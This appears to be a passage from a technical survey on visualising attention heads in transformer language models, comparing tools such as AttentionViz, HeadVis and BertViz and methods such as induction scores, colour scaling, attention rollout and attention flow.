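Yeh and colleagues found that the shape of a head's plot often indicates its kind of attention pattern. Several heads in layer 3 of BERT form spirals, and colouring the points by position showed that the tokens run along the spiral in order. In individual sentences, these heads did attend to neighbouring tokens. Heads in which each token's query overlaps with its own key mostly attend to the same token or to other copies of it. Searching for a word highlights it in all the plots at once. The matches are scattered if a head attends by position, but form a few clusters if it attends by meaning.

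The plots are much less useful for finding dormant heads. They give every token the same space, however much attention it receives. The sentences average about 25 tokens, so only about one key in 25 belongs to a first token, yet in many GPT-2 heads those keys receive most of the attention. Two points from different sentences can also lie side by side, although neither token can attend to the other. The plots also leave out value vectors, which Yeh and colleagues defer to future work, and they say it isn't clear how to display them alongside queries and keys.

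The tool's developers interviewed five machine learning researchers before designing it and showed the result to four experts, two of them from the original group. Several found the grid of all heads the most novel and valuable part. Two noticed unprompted that GPT-2 sends much of its attention to the first token, and all four were surprised by it. But one asked how to tell whether to trust shapes that the projection may have distorted, and another worried that showing every head would be overwhelming and asked for a summary. The four interviews show that specialists find the tool interesting, but not whether its users reach correct conclusions.

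### Heads as points

A display can cover much more text if it shows each head as a single point instead of a whole plot. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built for studying individual heads. It opens with a scatter plot of all heads. The user chooses what each axis and the colour represent, for example the layer, the entropy of the attention weights or how strongly the head attends to the previous token. Luger and colleagues look for heads at the extremes, because these often do something interpretable.

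The induction score, used to identify induction heads, is a head's average attention weight from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence, measured on an ordinary collection of texts. It is reliable for literal repetition, which is typical of induction heads in early layers. Heads in later layers often match more loosely, for instance by linking a word to its translation or to a rhyme. The score does not track these looser matches, so a head that makes many of them can still score low.

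The scores in the scatter plot also can't show whether a head is dormant. In Anthropic's *headvis*, the released code for the tool, they all come from the attention weights or from the raw scores before the softmax, so they can't distinguish head A from head B in the earlier comparison. To separate active heads from dormant ones, a user would have to add the output norm as another axis.

*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring language models, now offers the tool for over 36,000 heads in 37 models. Its Head Finder lists the heads with the highest values of a chosen score. All the scores come from the same collection of texts, which makes them easier to compare than scores from different prompts. But some head always comes first in the list, even in a model where no head has a high score.

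Lin and Chanin's example is an induction head in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which they describe as having 24 layers of 8 heads, or 192 heads in total. Only 6 of those layers use softmax attention, so only 48 heads have ordinary attention maps. In a hybrid model like this one, the head count can greatly overstate how many maps there are to inspect.

A scatter plot of two scores places heads close together if they have similar values on both, even if they differ in other ways. Other displays compare many properties at once. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) used 21 numbers, calculated over a whole corpus, to describe how far away each of BERT-Large's 384 heads attends, then grouped the heads into types with a clustering algorithm.

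*Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* extends this idea to several models. It runs them on varied prompts and describes each attention map by a list of hand-designed features. It then puts the features on a common scale and uses principal component analysis to reduce them to the few directions in which the maps differ most. Each map becomes a point, and each head becomes a cloud of points, one per prompt. The paper uses the distance between each pair of clouds to place the heads on a plot, where heads with similar patterns lie close together.

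Suppose one head gives the first token 0.5 of its attention on every prompt, while another gives it 0.9 on prose and 0.1 on code. If the prompts are half prose and half code, both heads average 0.5. The distance between the centres of their clouds would then be zero on this feature, but a distance that compares the whole clouds would separate them. With either distance, the final map shows the second head as a single point, so readers can't see that its behaviour depends on the text. The map is most useful for finding heads that resemble a known one, such as an induction head in another model.

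### Only what one prediction uses

The designs so far show every head and leave the user to judge which ones matter. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LM Transparency Tool*, instead start from one predicted token and show only the parts of the model that contributed to it. They argue that many heads are dormant except in specific cases, so a head is worth examining only on examples where it is active.

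The display is a graph whose nodes are the residual stream vectors at each token after each block. Lines show where attention carries information from one token to another, and squares mark the feedforward blocks. The tool starts at the prediction and works backwards, keeping only the connections whose estimated importance exceeds a threshold. Each line combines all the heads in a layer, and clicking on it shows which head is mainly responsible for the connection and how important the others are.

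For a selected head, the tool displays the attention map next to a contribution map. The weights in each row of the attention map always sum to 1, whereas the contributions sum to the head's overall importance at that step. The contribution map of a dormant head should therefore be dark even if its attention map has a bright first column, a difference that the attention-only displays do not show.

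"Dormant" has a narrower sense here than in Guo and colleagues' definition. If a head writes a long vector at some token that this prediction never uses, the head is active by their definition but absent from the graph. In examples from a small version of GPT-2, the graph is wide for some predictions and narrow for others, so the number of visible connections varies even within one text.

The importance values are estimates from a single run of the model. Tufanov and colleagues report that this is about 100 times faster than activation patching, the usual method, which replaces the outputs of components one after another and reruns the model each time. The speed makes an interactive display practical, and they tested theirs on models with up to 30 billion parameters. But we can't tell from these estimates what would happen if a head were removed, since other heads might supply the same information.

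### Colour scales and hidden sinks

Two displays with the same design and data can make different heads look dormant if they convert numbers to brightness differently. Suppose four heads have average output norms of 0.02, 0.04, 0.40 and 2.00. On a linear scale from 0 to 2, their cells have 1%, 2%, 20% and 100% of full brightness, so the first two are practically black. On a logarithmic scale from 0.02 to 2, the cells have 0%, 15%, 65% and 100%. The third head then looks almost as active as the fourth, although its average output norm is a fifth as large.

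A separate scale for each layer has the same weakness as the normalised scores, because one head in every layer gets full brightness however short its output vector is. Separate scales help readers compare heads within a layer, but not judge how much a layer contributes.

For attention maps, the effect of the colour scale depends on whether the tool hides the sink. In an ordinary causal model, the first token attends only to itself, so every map has a weight of exactly 1 in its top left corner. Scaling each map to its own largest weight changes nothing as long as that corner is included. If the tool hides the first column, the largest remaining weight can be tiny, and the same scaling can make a dormant head look fully active.

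Head A gives 0.95 of its attention to the first token and 0.05 to the current one. Let head D do the reverse, with 0.05 on the first token and 0.95 on the current one. From the second row on, the diagonals of their maps have these brightness values:

| Display | Diagonal of head A | Diagonal of head D |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, one scale for all heads | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| First column hidden, one scale for all heads | 0.05 | 0.95 |
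| First column hidden, one scale per head | 1 | 1 |
| First column hidden, each row rescaled to sum to 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two heads become indistinguishable in the last two displays. AttentionViz uses the last method in its view of individual sentences, where users can hide the first token in GPT-2 and the tool rescales the remaining weights. This shows the renormalised weights from the gating formula without the gate, which is useful for seeing what a mostly closed head would attend to if it opened, but a bad way to tell whether the head is open.

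Hiding the sink while keeping one scale for all heads usually makes dormant heads easier to spot, because the remaining brightness then follows the gate. This fails for heads like B, whose first token has a long value vector. Nearly all of B's output comes from the hidden column, so B looks dormant although it is active.

A tool also has to account for the sink's position. When HeadVis calculates a head's largest attention weight, it skips the first row and the first column. Otherwise, every head in an ordinary causal model would have a maximum of 1, because the first token can attend only to itself. Under this rule, head A has a maximum of 0.05. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the sink is mostly the second token, so a dormant head could still have a maximum close to 1.

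Mantis goes further and excludes the first token, all punctuation and a standard list of common English words. Users can't turn these filters off. Excluding punctuation helps with models such as Llama 2, where full stops also act as sinks. The word list is riskier, because the usual version includes "not". A head that mainly attends to negations in the document would appear dark, even if the answer to the question depends on it.

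### Cut-offs

Drawing every weight makes a display unreadable, so most tools leave some out. AttentionViz draws lines for only the two largest weights of each token in its scatter plots, and draws every connection with a weight above 0.1 in one of its image views.

A head that spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens gives each a weight of 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.1, the tool draws no lines for this head, so it looks dormant. But if its value vectors are independent with norm 1, its output has a norm of about 0.22, more than twice that of head A. If the tool instead always draws the two largest weights for each token, every head has the same number of lines and none can look dormant.

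A tool can also select whole heads by either a fixed share or a fixed threshold. Mantis has a button for the top 10% of heads, which in a model with 1,024 heads would select about 102 on any text, whether 20 or 500 of them contribute. A fixed threshold lets the number vary, but it only works if scores are comparable across layers and texts.

The graph in the LM Transparency Tool hides connections below a threshold, and many small hidden contributions can add up to a large one. Suppose that one connection accounts for 70% of an update and thirty others for 1% each. With a threshold of 0.5%, the graph shows all 31 connections. With a threshold of 2%, it shows only the largest, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the whole update comes from that connection. Users can change the threshold, and trying several values is useful before concluding that a component played no part.

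### Long prompts

Longer texts dim some attention patterns more than others. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of 0.1 after 10 tokens and 0.001 after 1,000. Ordinary screens have 256 levels of brightness per colour, so on a linear scale from 0 to 1, any weight below about 0.002 appears black. This head's map would be completely black from about the 510th row on. On the same scale, a dormant head that puts 0.95 on the first token keeps a bright column at any length, so it stands out more than the other head on a long prompt.

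Shrinking the maps causes further trouble. With 1,000 tokens and a 32-by-32 grid of maps on a 4K monitor, each pixel has to represent a block of about 15 by 15 weights. Compare a head that always attends to the previous token with one that gives 0.95 of its attention to the first. Their patterns have very different brightness depending on how the tool fills each pixel:

| What each pixel shows | Previous-token head | Sink head |
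|---|---|---|
| The average of the block | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| The largest weight in the block | 1 | 0.95 |
| One sampled weight, from every 15th row and column | 0 | 0.95 |

Averaging makes both patterns almost invisible. Sampling erases the previous-token pattern except in the top left corner, because the sampled tokens are 15 positions apart and so never adjacent. Showing the largest weight in each block preserves both patterns, but makes a block with one high weight look the same as a block full of them. This is the safest choice for finding heads that may be active, because users can rule out a false alarm by enlarging the map but have no reason to enlarge a map that looks empty.

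First-token scores and gates also change with prompt length, so grids of such scores for different prompts are comparable only if the prompts have similar lengths.

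## Displays of one head and its tokens

A reader can use a grid or a ranking to choose a head, then open a display of that head alone, which has room to show the tokens. This display can be a heat map, which colours the cells of the attention map, or a line diagram, which draws each weight as a line between two tokens.

### Heat maps and line diagrams

In a heat map, each row shows where one token gets its information, and each column shows which tokens attend to a given token. The causal mask leaves the area above the diagonal empty. In standard attention, each row sums to 1, but column totals vary. In the map for "the cat sat", they are 1.42, 1.40 and 0.18. Early tokens tend to have larger totals because more tokens can attend to them, so a fairly bright column near the left edge doesn't necessarily mark an important word.

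The attention-head view in BertViz draws one of the model view's line diagrams at full size, again with the attending tokens on the left. A heavier line means a larger weight. Each head has its own colour, so users can overlay several heads from one layer. When a user selects a token, the view shows only that token's lines and shades the tokens they lead to. A causal head has 210 lines for a text of 20 tokens and 5,050 for 100 tokens, so the design suits short texts.

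Vig used this view to compare two prompts that differ by only one word, which makes the comparison easy to read. Both begin with a doctor asking a nurse a question, but the next sentence starts with "She" in one and "He" in the other. In one GPT-2 head, "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". One pair of prompts is weak evidence of gender bias, though, and the lines don't show whether this head affects what the model writes next.

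### From a weight back to the query and key

The neuron view in BertViz is the display that follows the calculation from query and key to the softmax, starting from an attending token that the user selects. For "sat" in the toy head, whose query is (2, 1), the columns would be:

| Token | Key | Products, entry by entry | Sum | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.088 |
| cat | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.734 |
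| sat | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.178 |

The first entry gives "cat" its high score. GPT-2's queries and keys each have 64 entries, so the view draws them as strips of coloured cells, blue for positive values and orange for negative ones.

In *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, Vig (2019) examined the query and key vectors of head 10 in layer 1 of GPT-2. The head's attention fades gradually with distance. The queries are nearly the same for every token except the first, so the attending word makes little difference and the fading must come from the keys. Only a few of the 64 entries in each vector seem to produce it. Vig suggests that changing those entries could make the head attend over longer or shorter distances, but he didn't test this.

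The individual query and key entries are less fundamental than they look in the display. Rotating all queries and keys by 45 degrees changes the entries but leaves every dot product, and so every attention weight, unchanged. In the toy head, the query for "sat" would become (0.71, 2.12) and the key of "cat" (1.41, 1.41). Their entry-by-entry products would be 1 and 3 instead of 4 and 0, so a reader would attribute the score mainly to the second entry instead of the first, though the sum is still 4. A model like GPT-2 would behave identically with its query and key matrices rotated to match.

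### Five recognisable patterns

| Pattern | On a heat map | In a line diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | A stripe just below the main diagonal | Parallel lines, each rising by one token |
| First token | A bright first column | Lines that all meet at the top right |
| Delimiter | Bright columns or single cells at punctuation marks or line breaks | Lines that meet at those tokens |
| Same token | The main diagonal, with extra cells where a word has occurred before | Horizontal lines, with others leading to earlier copies |
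| Induction | In repeated text, a stripe parallel to the main diagonal | Parallel lines from the repeat to the original, one token past the match |

Vig noticed in 2019 that many GPT-2 heads have the first-token pattern. He called it a null pattern and thought a head produces it when the text lacks the property the head detects. He also suggested giving models a dedicated null position. He wasn't sure this would improve them, but it would separate unused attention from real attention to the first word. The learned sink in GPT-OSS now does roughly this.

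Attention to delimiters can indicate either a sink or a head that uses the delimiters in a calculation. If most tokens attend to an earlier full stop, the full stop is probably a sink, as in Llama 2, and its column in the heat map is bright all the way down. But Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from each line break to a previous one and helps calculate the current line's width. Its heat map has bright cells only where the row and the column both belong to line breaks.

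Head 1 in layer 0 of GPT-2 responds to word identity, but a short text can hide this. On "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", Vig saw each token attend to itself and described the head as position-based. No token occurs twice in that text, so attending to the same position and attending to the same word look identical. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences about people giving things to each other, ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. This head was among the three that attended most strongly to the earlier copy of the current token.

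Repeated text separates the patterns. A token at position $i$ in the repeat attends to position $i-1$ in a previous-token head, $i-100$ in a same-token head and $i-99$ in an induction head. The same-token and induction stripes are only one cell apart, so they merge if a tool shrinks the map. Calculating a score from the exact cells for each pattern avoids this. Head 2 in layer 2, which Vig had identified as a previous-token head, was also one of the top two previous-token heads on the random text.

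### An induction head on a repeated name

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, name the two parts of an induction head's job. Prefix matching is finding the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and copying is making that token more likely to come next.

Lin and Chanin show such a head in Qwen3.5-0.8B on a text that mentions the species "Glenea anticepunctata" several times. When the user points at a token in the name, orange lines lead back to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. Grey lines lead to later tokens that attend to the selected token.

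Suppose the tokeniser splits the name into "Gl", "enea", "antice", "punct" and "ata", and "is" follows the first mention. The splits and the weights below are invented.

| Current token, second mention | Attends to, first mention | Weight | Becomes more likely as the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gl | enea | 0.6 | enea |
| enea | antice | 0.9 | antice |
| antice | punct | 0.9 | punct |
| punct | ata | 0.9 | ata |
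| ata | is | 0.7 | is |

This name probably appeared rarely or never in the model's training data, but the model can now copy it from the text. The head can't predict that the name is about to appear, because it has nothing to match until "Gl" arrives. It also doesn't stop copying where the name ends, so after "ata" it makes "is" more likely, which is wrong if the second mention continues with "feeds". During the first mention there is no earlier copy, so the head often attends to a sink instead.

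The map doesn't show an earlier step that the head depends on. When the head processes the second "Gl", it has to find "enea", but the token "enea" doesn't itself indicate that "Gl" came before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer has already copied that information into the residual stream at "enea", and the induction head's key uses it. One-layer models therefore can't normally form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by letting each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it. With that change, even one-layer models became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens.

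The model in the Qwen example uses gated softmax attention, according to the model card from its developer, Alibaba's Qwen team. If the gate works as it does in Qwen3-Next, the lines don't show how much of the head's output passes through it.

### The induction score

To write the induction score as a formula, let $R$ be the set of positions whose token has occurred before, and for each such position $i$ let $P(i)$ be the earlier positions with the same token. Then

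$$S = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\;\sum_{j\in P(i)} a_{i,\,j+1}$$

For the five tokens in the table, the score is (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.7) / 5 = 0.8. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) scales its version the same way, so a head that always matches perfectly scores 1.

The inner sum matters when a name occurs more than twice. At the third mention, a perfect head might split its attention equally between the two earlier copies. Adding the two weights gives 1, while averaging them gives 0.5. Luger and colleagues define their score as an average over pairs of tokens, which, taken literally, lowers a head's score when a name is repeated often. Scores from different tools are comparable only if the tools treat this case the same way.

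The score also depends on the text, because words such as "the" often recur without the same word following. Suppose the passage about the species also contains 15 such repeats, and the head correctly does not respond to them. A score that counts every repeated token then falls from 0.8 to 4/20, or 0.2, while one that counts only repeats followed by the same token as before stays at 0.8.

Many researchers therefore use repeated sequences of random tokens, where every repeat continues in the same way and general knowledge of language doesn't help predict the next token. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) used 50 random tokens, repeated four times, and averaged the scores over five such sequences. About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B (roughly 31 of 1,024) scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language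 Models* (2026) averaged over 25 sequences to make the scores more reliable, and applied the test to speech tokens as well as text.

Tests on random tokens can miss what a head does on real text. Head 10 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small attends from a repeated name to its earlier copy, but only for names, so a same-token test on random tokens missed it. *Interpretability in the Wild* found the behaviour in the head's attention maps on web text. Olsson and colleagues found that leaving out the start marker gave anomalously low scores to some heads that did match prefixes on real text. They don't give a reason, but it may be that the heads lacked an attention sink.

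A high score also covers only half of the definition, since attention weights can't show copying. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism* argues that prefix matching is enough to identify the heads. Olsson and colleagues measured both properties, with copying on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats text literally | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translates | 0.85 | 0.20 |
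| Matches abstract patterns | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translating head has the second-highest prefix score and by far the lowest copying score. On a sentence in English, French and German, it attends to the word that comes next in meaning, and its stripe on the heat map isn't straight because the languages order their words differently. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process its output further before it affects the prediction. The induction score is therefore good for finding candidates, but a head's rank on it indicates little about how strongly the head copies.

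Induction heads attract much interest because they may account for much of in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues define as the improvement in predictions as a text gets longer. When they removed these heads from small models without feedforward blocks, almost all of the improvement disappeared. They didn't remove any heads from their largest models, so their evidence for those models is limited to correlations and examples.

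### From one prompt to many

HeadVis shows texts from a large corpus, starting with those where the chosen head attends most strongly. It colours the tokens in each text instead of drawing a full heat map. Each token's colour shows its largest attention weight as a query, which is the highest value in its row of the attention matrix. A keyboard shortcut switches the colouring to each token's largest weight as a key, the highest value in its column. In the species example, the query view highlights the second mention and the key view highlights the first. Pointing at a token shows where it attends.

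Luger and colleagues demonstrate this with a head that handles rhyme. In one text, some tokens were bright because of ordinary induction. The word "gleam" was also bright, although it had not occurred earlier in the text. Pointing at it showed that the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The head matches the sound at the end of the line and copies what came next, making a line break more likely after "gleam".

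Colouring each token by its largest attention weight makes long texts readable, but it hides how the rest of the attention is spread. HeadVis leaves out the first token when it computes the maximum, so a token that gives 0.05 to each of 20 others looks as dim as one that gives 0.05 to one ordinary token and the rest to a sink at the first token.

The tool also ranks tokens by the average attention they give or receive. For one head in the middle layers, both lists consisted mostly of places, with some people and team names. The lists identified a topic but not a rule for where the head attends, and reading example texts didn't make the rule clear, so Luger and colleagues wrote their own sentences. In 185 sentences, they claimed that five cities were all in one country when exactly one was foreign. The country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others in 98% of these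 sentences. Even with this result, they found many of the head's corpus examples hard to explain.

### What the HeadVis release contains

Anthropic released the part of HeadVis that users see, but not the programs that supply it with data.

| Part | What the release includes | What users have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Pages for browsing heads and example texts | Working code | Prepared data files |
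| Program that runs a model over a corpus | An outline and exact data formats | The code, a model and a corpus |
| Server for entering new prompts | An outline | The code and a running model |
| Server for splitting a weight into features | An outline | The code and a trained feature dictionary |
| Ranking of all heads by their weight on a chosen pair of tokens | Nothing | The whole function |

The pages work without a server once the data files exist. A public demonstration covers all heads of Gemma 3 1B and some of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code, and Luger and colleagues suggest asking Claude to write the missing parts. A mistake in those parts, such as shifting the columns by one, could make a same-token head look like an induction head. A repeated random sequence is a simple test of the finished tool, because the correct cells are known in advance.

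### What the strongest examples hide

Sorting texts by a head's largest attention weight favours whatever makes the head attend most sharply, even if that is rare. Suppose a head reaches a weight of 0.99 on one text in 10,000 because of an unusual date format, and 0.6 on half of all texts because of a more common pattern. In a corpus of a million texts, the 100 strongest examples would all contain the date format. A user who saw only those examples would describe the head as a date detector and miss what it usually does.

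HeadVis partly corrects for this by dividing a head's examples into ten equal groups by strength and letting users browse each one. But in the same corpus, the strongest group would have 100,000 texts, and only 100 of them would contain the date format. A random sample of 20 texts from that group would include one of these about 2% of the time. Users therefore need both the top examples and a sample from each group, because the top examples leave out the common behaviour and the samples will usually miss the rare one.

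A head's known function can be missing from its top examples too. Earlier research found that one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. When Luger and colleagues viewed this head in HeadVis, none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions, which make up only a small part of the corpus. They concluded that the head has a more general role in repeating relevant content from earlier in a text, and that answering multiple-choice questions is one case of this.

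A description based on examples can be right about what a head does but too broad. The head that measures line width also links the two tokens of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in "1776". The examples suggested that it does this for all years from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Someone browsing examples would probably not notice that the last thirteen years were missing.

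The choice of corpus can change what a head appears to do. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) reported a similar problem for single neurons, which are individual numbers in the model's internal vectors. The sentences that activated one neuron most strongly looked coherent within each dataset, but across datasets they suggested at least three different meanings. Many other neurons behaved similarly. There is no reason to expect heads to be immune, since the Llama 2 head described earlier is dormant on Wikipedia and active on code. Lin and Chanin used a version of the Pile, a mixed collection of text, for all their HeadVis pages, including those for models later trained to hold conversations, so behaviour specific to conversations could easily be missing.

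A varied corpus helps to some extent. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied heads together with the neurons they activate, and checked that the top examples for each head-neuron pair came from at least two parts of the Pile. It also removed heads and found that the probability of the expected token fell more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it was not. This tests the description against the model's behaviour, but only for strong activations, because the study left weaker ones to future work.

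Weak attention can matter too. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, head 8 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small puts less than 0.1 of its attention on the token an induction head should attend to, though no other token except the start of the text gets more. Replacing the head's output with its output on a different sentence showed that the head contributes to the model's answer. A page of the strongest examples is unlikely to show this weak attention. The saved data may also omit it, because the recommended practice for HeadVis files is to keep only the largest weights in each row or those above a threshold. A blank cell in such a file can mean a small weight, so anyone studying weak behaviour needs to run the model again and keep every weight.

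## Why the whole and the single head must be seen together

A display of all heads helps a reader choose which ones to examine, and a display of one head helps the reader work out what it does. The argument for using them together rests on four claims:

1. A large model has too many heads to open one by one.
2. Which heads matter changes with the input.
3. A score or an average over many heads hides what each head does.
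4. A display of one head hides what the other heads do at the same token.

If all four claims are true, a reader needs an overview to pick heads, has to open those heads to understand them, and then has to return to the overview to see what else was active. The evidence is better for some of the claims than for others.

### Opening every head

Researchers can inspect every head in a small model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this by hand for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They worked with features, which are directions in a model's internal vectors that stand for interpretable properties. To find the features for each attention layer, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a vector down into a few such features. They then inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head.

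At ten minutes per head, inspecting every head takes 24 hours for GPT-2 small, about 170 hours for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and nearly 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, for the 405-billion-parameter model. So the first claim holds for large models, at least while people do the inspecting.

A catalogue made once can't replace the overview, because a head can behave differently on different texts. Kissane and colleagues tested two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens, varying how many tokens in a row matched an earlier passage. With a single matching token, head 5 had an induction score of about 0.7, while head 1 scored below 0.3. With two or more, head 1 scored above 0.7.

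They then took real texts in which at least two tokens matched and changed one of them so that only one still matched. Head 1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's still averaged 0.43. The two heads look like duplicates on a text with long repeats, but only head 5 seems to work on a text with short ones.

Three of the five researchers whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed before building AttentionViz wanted to compare heads so that they could prune or edit models. They reasoned that if two heads behave alike, one may be dispensable. But comparing heads on a single text could easily lead them to remove the wrong one.

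### What an average over heads hides

The simplest way to summarise a layer is to average its attention maps. Take a layer of eight heads and look at one attending token. Six heads are dormant and put 0.95 of their attention on the first token. The other two put 0.05 there and 0.90 on a target, "Paris" for one head and "1889" for the other. Each head spreads its last 0.05 over the remaining tokens. The average weight on the first token is

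$$\frac{6\times 0.95 + 2\times 0.05}{8} = 0.725$$

and each target gets 0.90/8, or about 0.11. The two heads that do the work have almost disappeared.

| Summary of the eight heads | First token | "Paris" | "1889" | All others together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Average without the first token, rescaled to sum to 1 | – | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Largest weight in any head | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | at most 0.05 each |

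Leaving out the first token helps a lot, because heads with closed gates then contribute little. Taking the largest weight helps even more, although a single head with one stray high weight would look just as important. But none of the three rows shows how many heads are involved. Eight identical heads that each put 0.725 on the first token and 0.1125 on each target would give the same average, but none of them would be dormant as the six are.

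The problem gets worse with more heads. In a layer of 64 heads with the same two active ones, the average attention weight is 0.92 on the first token and 0.014 on each target, which is nearly black on an ordinary colour scale.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention passes through many layers, which adds a second difficulty to that of averaging over heads. From the second layer on, the vector at a position already mixes information from several tokens, so a weight on that position is not simply a weight on the word there. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two summaries that trace attention back to the input tokens.

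Both begin with the average map of each layer, $\bar A^{(l)}$, and combine it with the identity matrix $I$, in which every token attends only to itself:

$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I$$

The identity matrix stands for the residual stream, which carries each token's vector forward unchanged. Attention rollout then multiplies the matrices of all $L$ layers:

$$R = \hat A^{(L)}\,\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

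Attention rollout treats each attention weight as the share of information that passes along a connection. It multiplies the shares along each route, then adds up the results for all routes between two tokens.

Suppose a model has two layers, both with the toy attention map for "the cat sat". After mixing in the identity matrix, the row for "cat" is 0.165 and 0.835, and the row for "sat" is 0.044, 0.367 and 0.589. Information from "the" can reach "sat" in the first layer and stay there (0.044 × 0.589 = 0.026), arrive only in the second layer (0.044), or travel through "cat" (0.165 × 0.367 = 0.061). The total is 0.130. Nearly half of it comes through "cat", and no single map shows that route.

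Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from one token to another. Each route carries only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the three routes from "the" carry 0.044, 0.044 and 0.165, or 0.253 in total.

| Attention from "sat" after two layers | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.130 | 0.523 | 0.347 |
| Flow | 0.253 | 0.734 | 0.589 |

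The rollout values sum to 1. The flow values don't, because the method calculates the maximum for each token separately.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small model with six layers of eight heads and no causal mask, which had to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence was singular or plural. They replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. They then compared the ranking of tokens by this effect with their ranking by attention. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings:

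| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention in that layer | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the later layers, both methods are far better than the plain average. But the plain average in layer 1 does nearly as well as either method after six layers. On a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences, the researchers instead compared each method with how sensitive the output was to small changes in each token's vector. The correlations were 0.09 for plain attention in the last layer, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, too low for any of the three to be much use.

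### What rollout and flow assume

Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity, and they note that one can also analyse each head separately. With averaged heads, both methods have the same problem as the eight-head example. Rollout would attribute 0.36 of the new vector to the first token, although the six dormant heads have written almost nothing. The fixed half for the residual stream is also an assumption, and it probably gives late layers too much influence, because an attention block's output tends to shrink relative to the stream in deeper layers.

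Abnar and Zuidema warned that in models with a causal mask both methods would favour the earliest tokens, and recommended correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to. The sink shows how large this bias can become. The first token attends only to itself, so weight that reaches it never leaves. If every later token gives the first one an average of 0.725 in each layer, the share that has not ended up there after 12 layers is

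$$(1-0.3625)^{12} \approx 0.0045$$

Rollout would then assign 99.5% of every token's information to the start of the text.

Even without a causal mask, the rows of a rollout can become alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij}-R_{kj}|$$

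They show that the total difference between any row and the average row is less than $2\kappa$. When $\kappa$ is small, a rollout therefore gives nearly the same list of tokens for every attending token. They found that $\kappa$ fell with depth in transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and similar data. They stress that this convergence alone is not evidence that a model has learned anything. They treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads, which leaves out value vectors, output projections and feedforward blocks.

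Rollout also gives the same result whichever answer the model scores highest, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. That paper uses rollout anyway because it stays close to the attention the model computed.

*AtMan* (2023), which presents a rival method based on manipulating attention, adapted rollout to models that generate text. On a reading-comprehension test, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. The comparison is a little unfair to rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema had tested only on models without a causal mask. The same paper judged that attention flow takes too much computation to run on large language models. Abnar and Zuidema estimated that the computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so a text ten times as long takes 10,000 times as much work.

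Rollout and flow can give a rough idea of which tokens matter in a small model without a causal mask. They do not help find active heads, because their first step is to average the heads.

### The line width head

Studying one head closely can also mislead a researcher who looks only at the task that made the head interesting. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) investigated how Claude Haiku 3.5 decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. On such text, certain early heads attend from each line break to the one before and help calculate the line's width. A researcher who saw the heads only on this text could easily conclude that this is their purpose.

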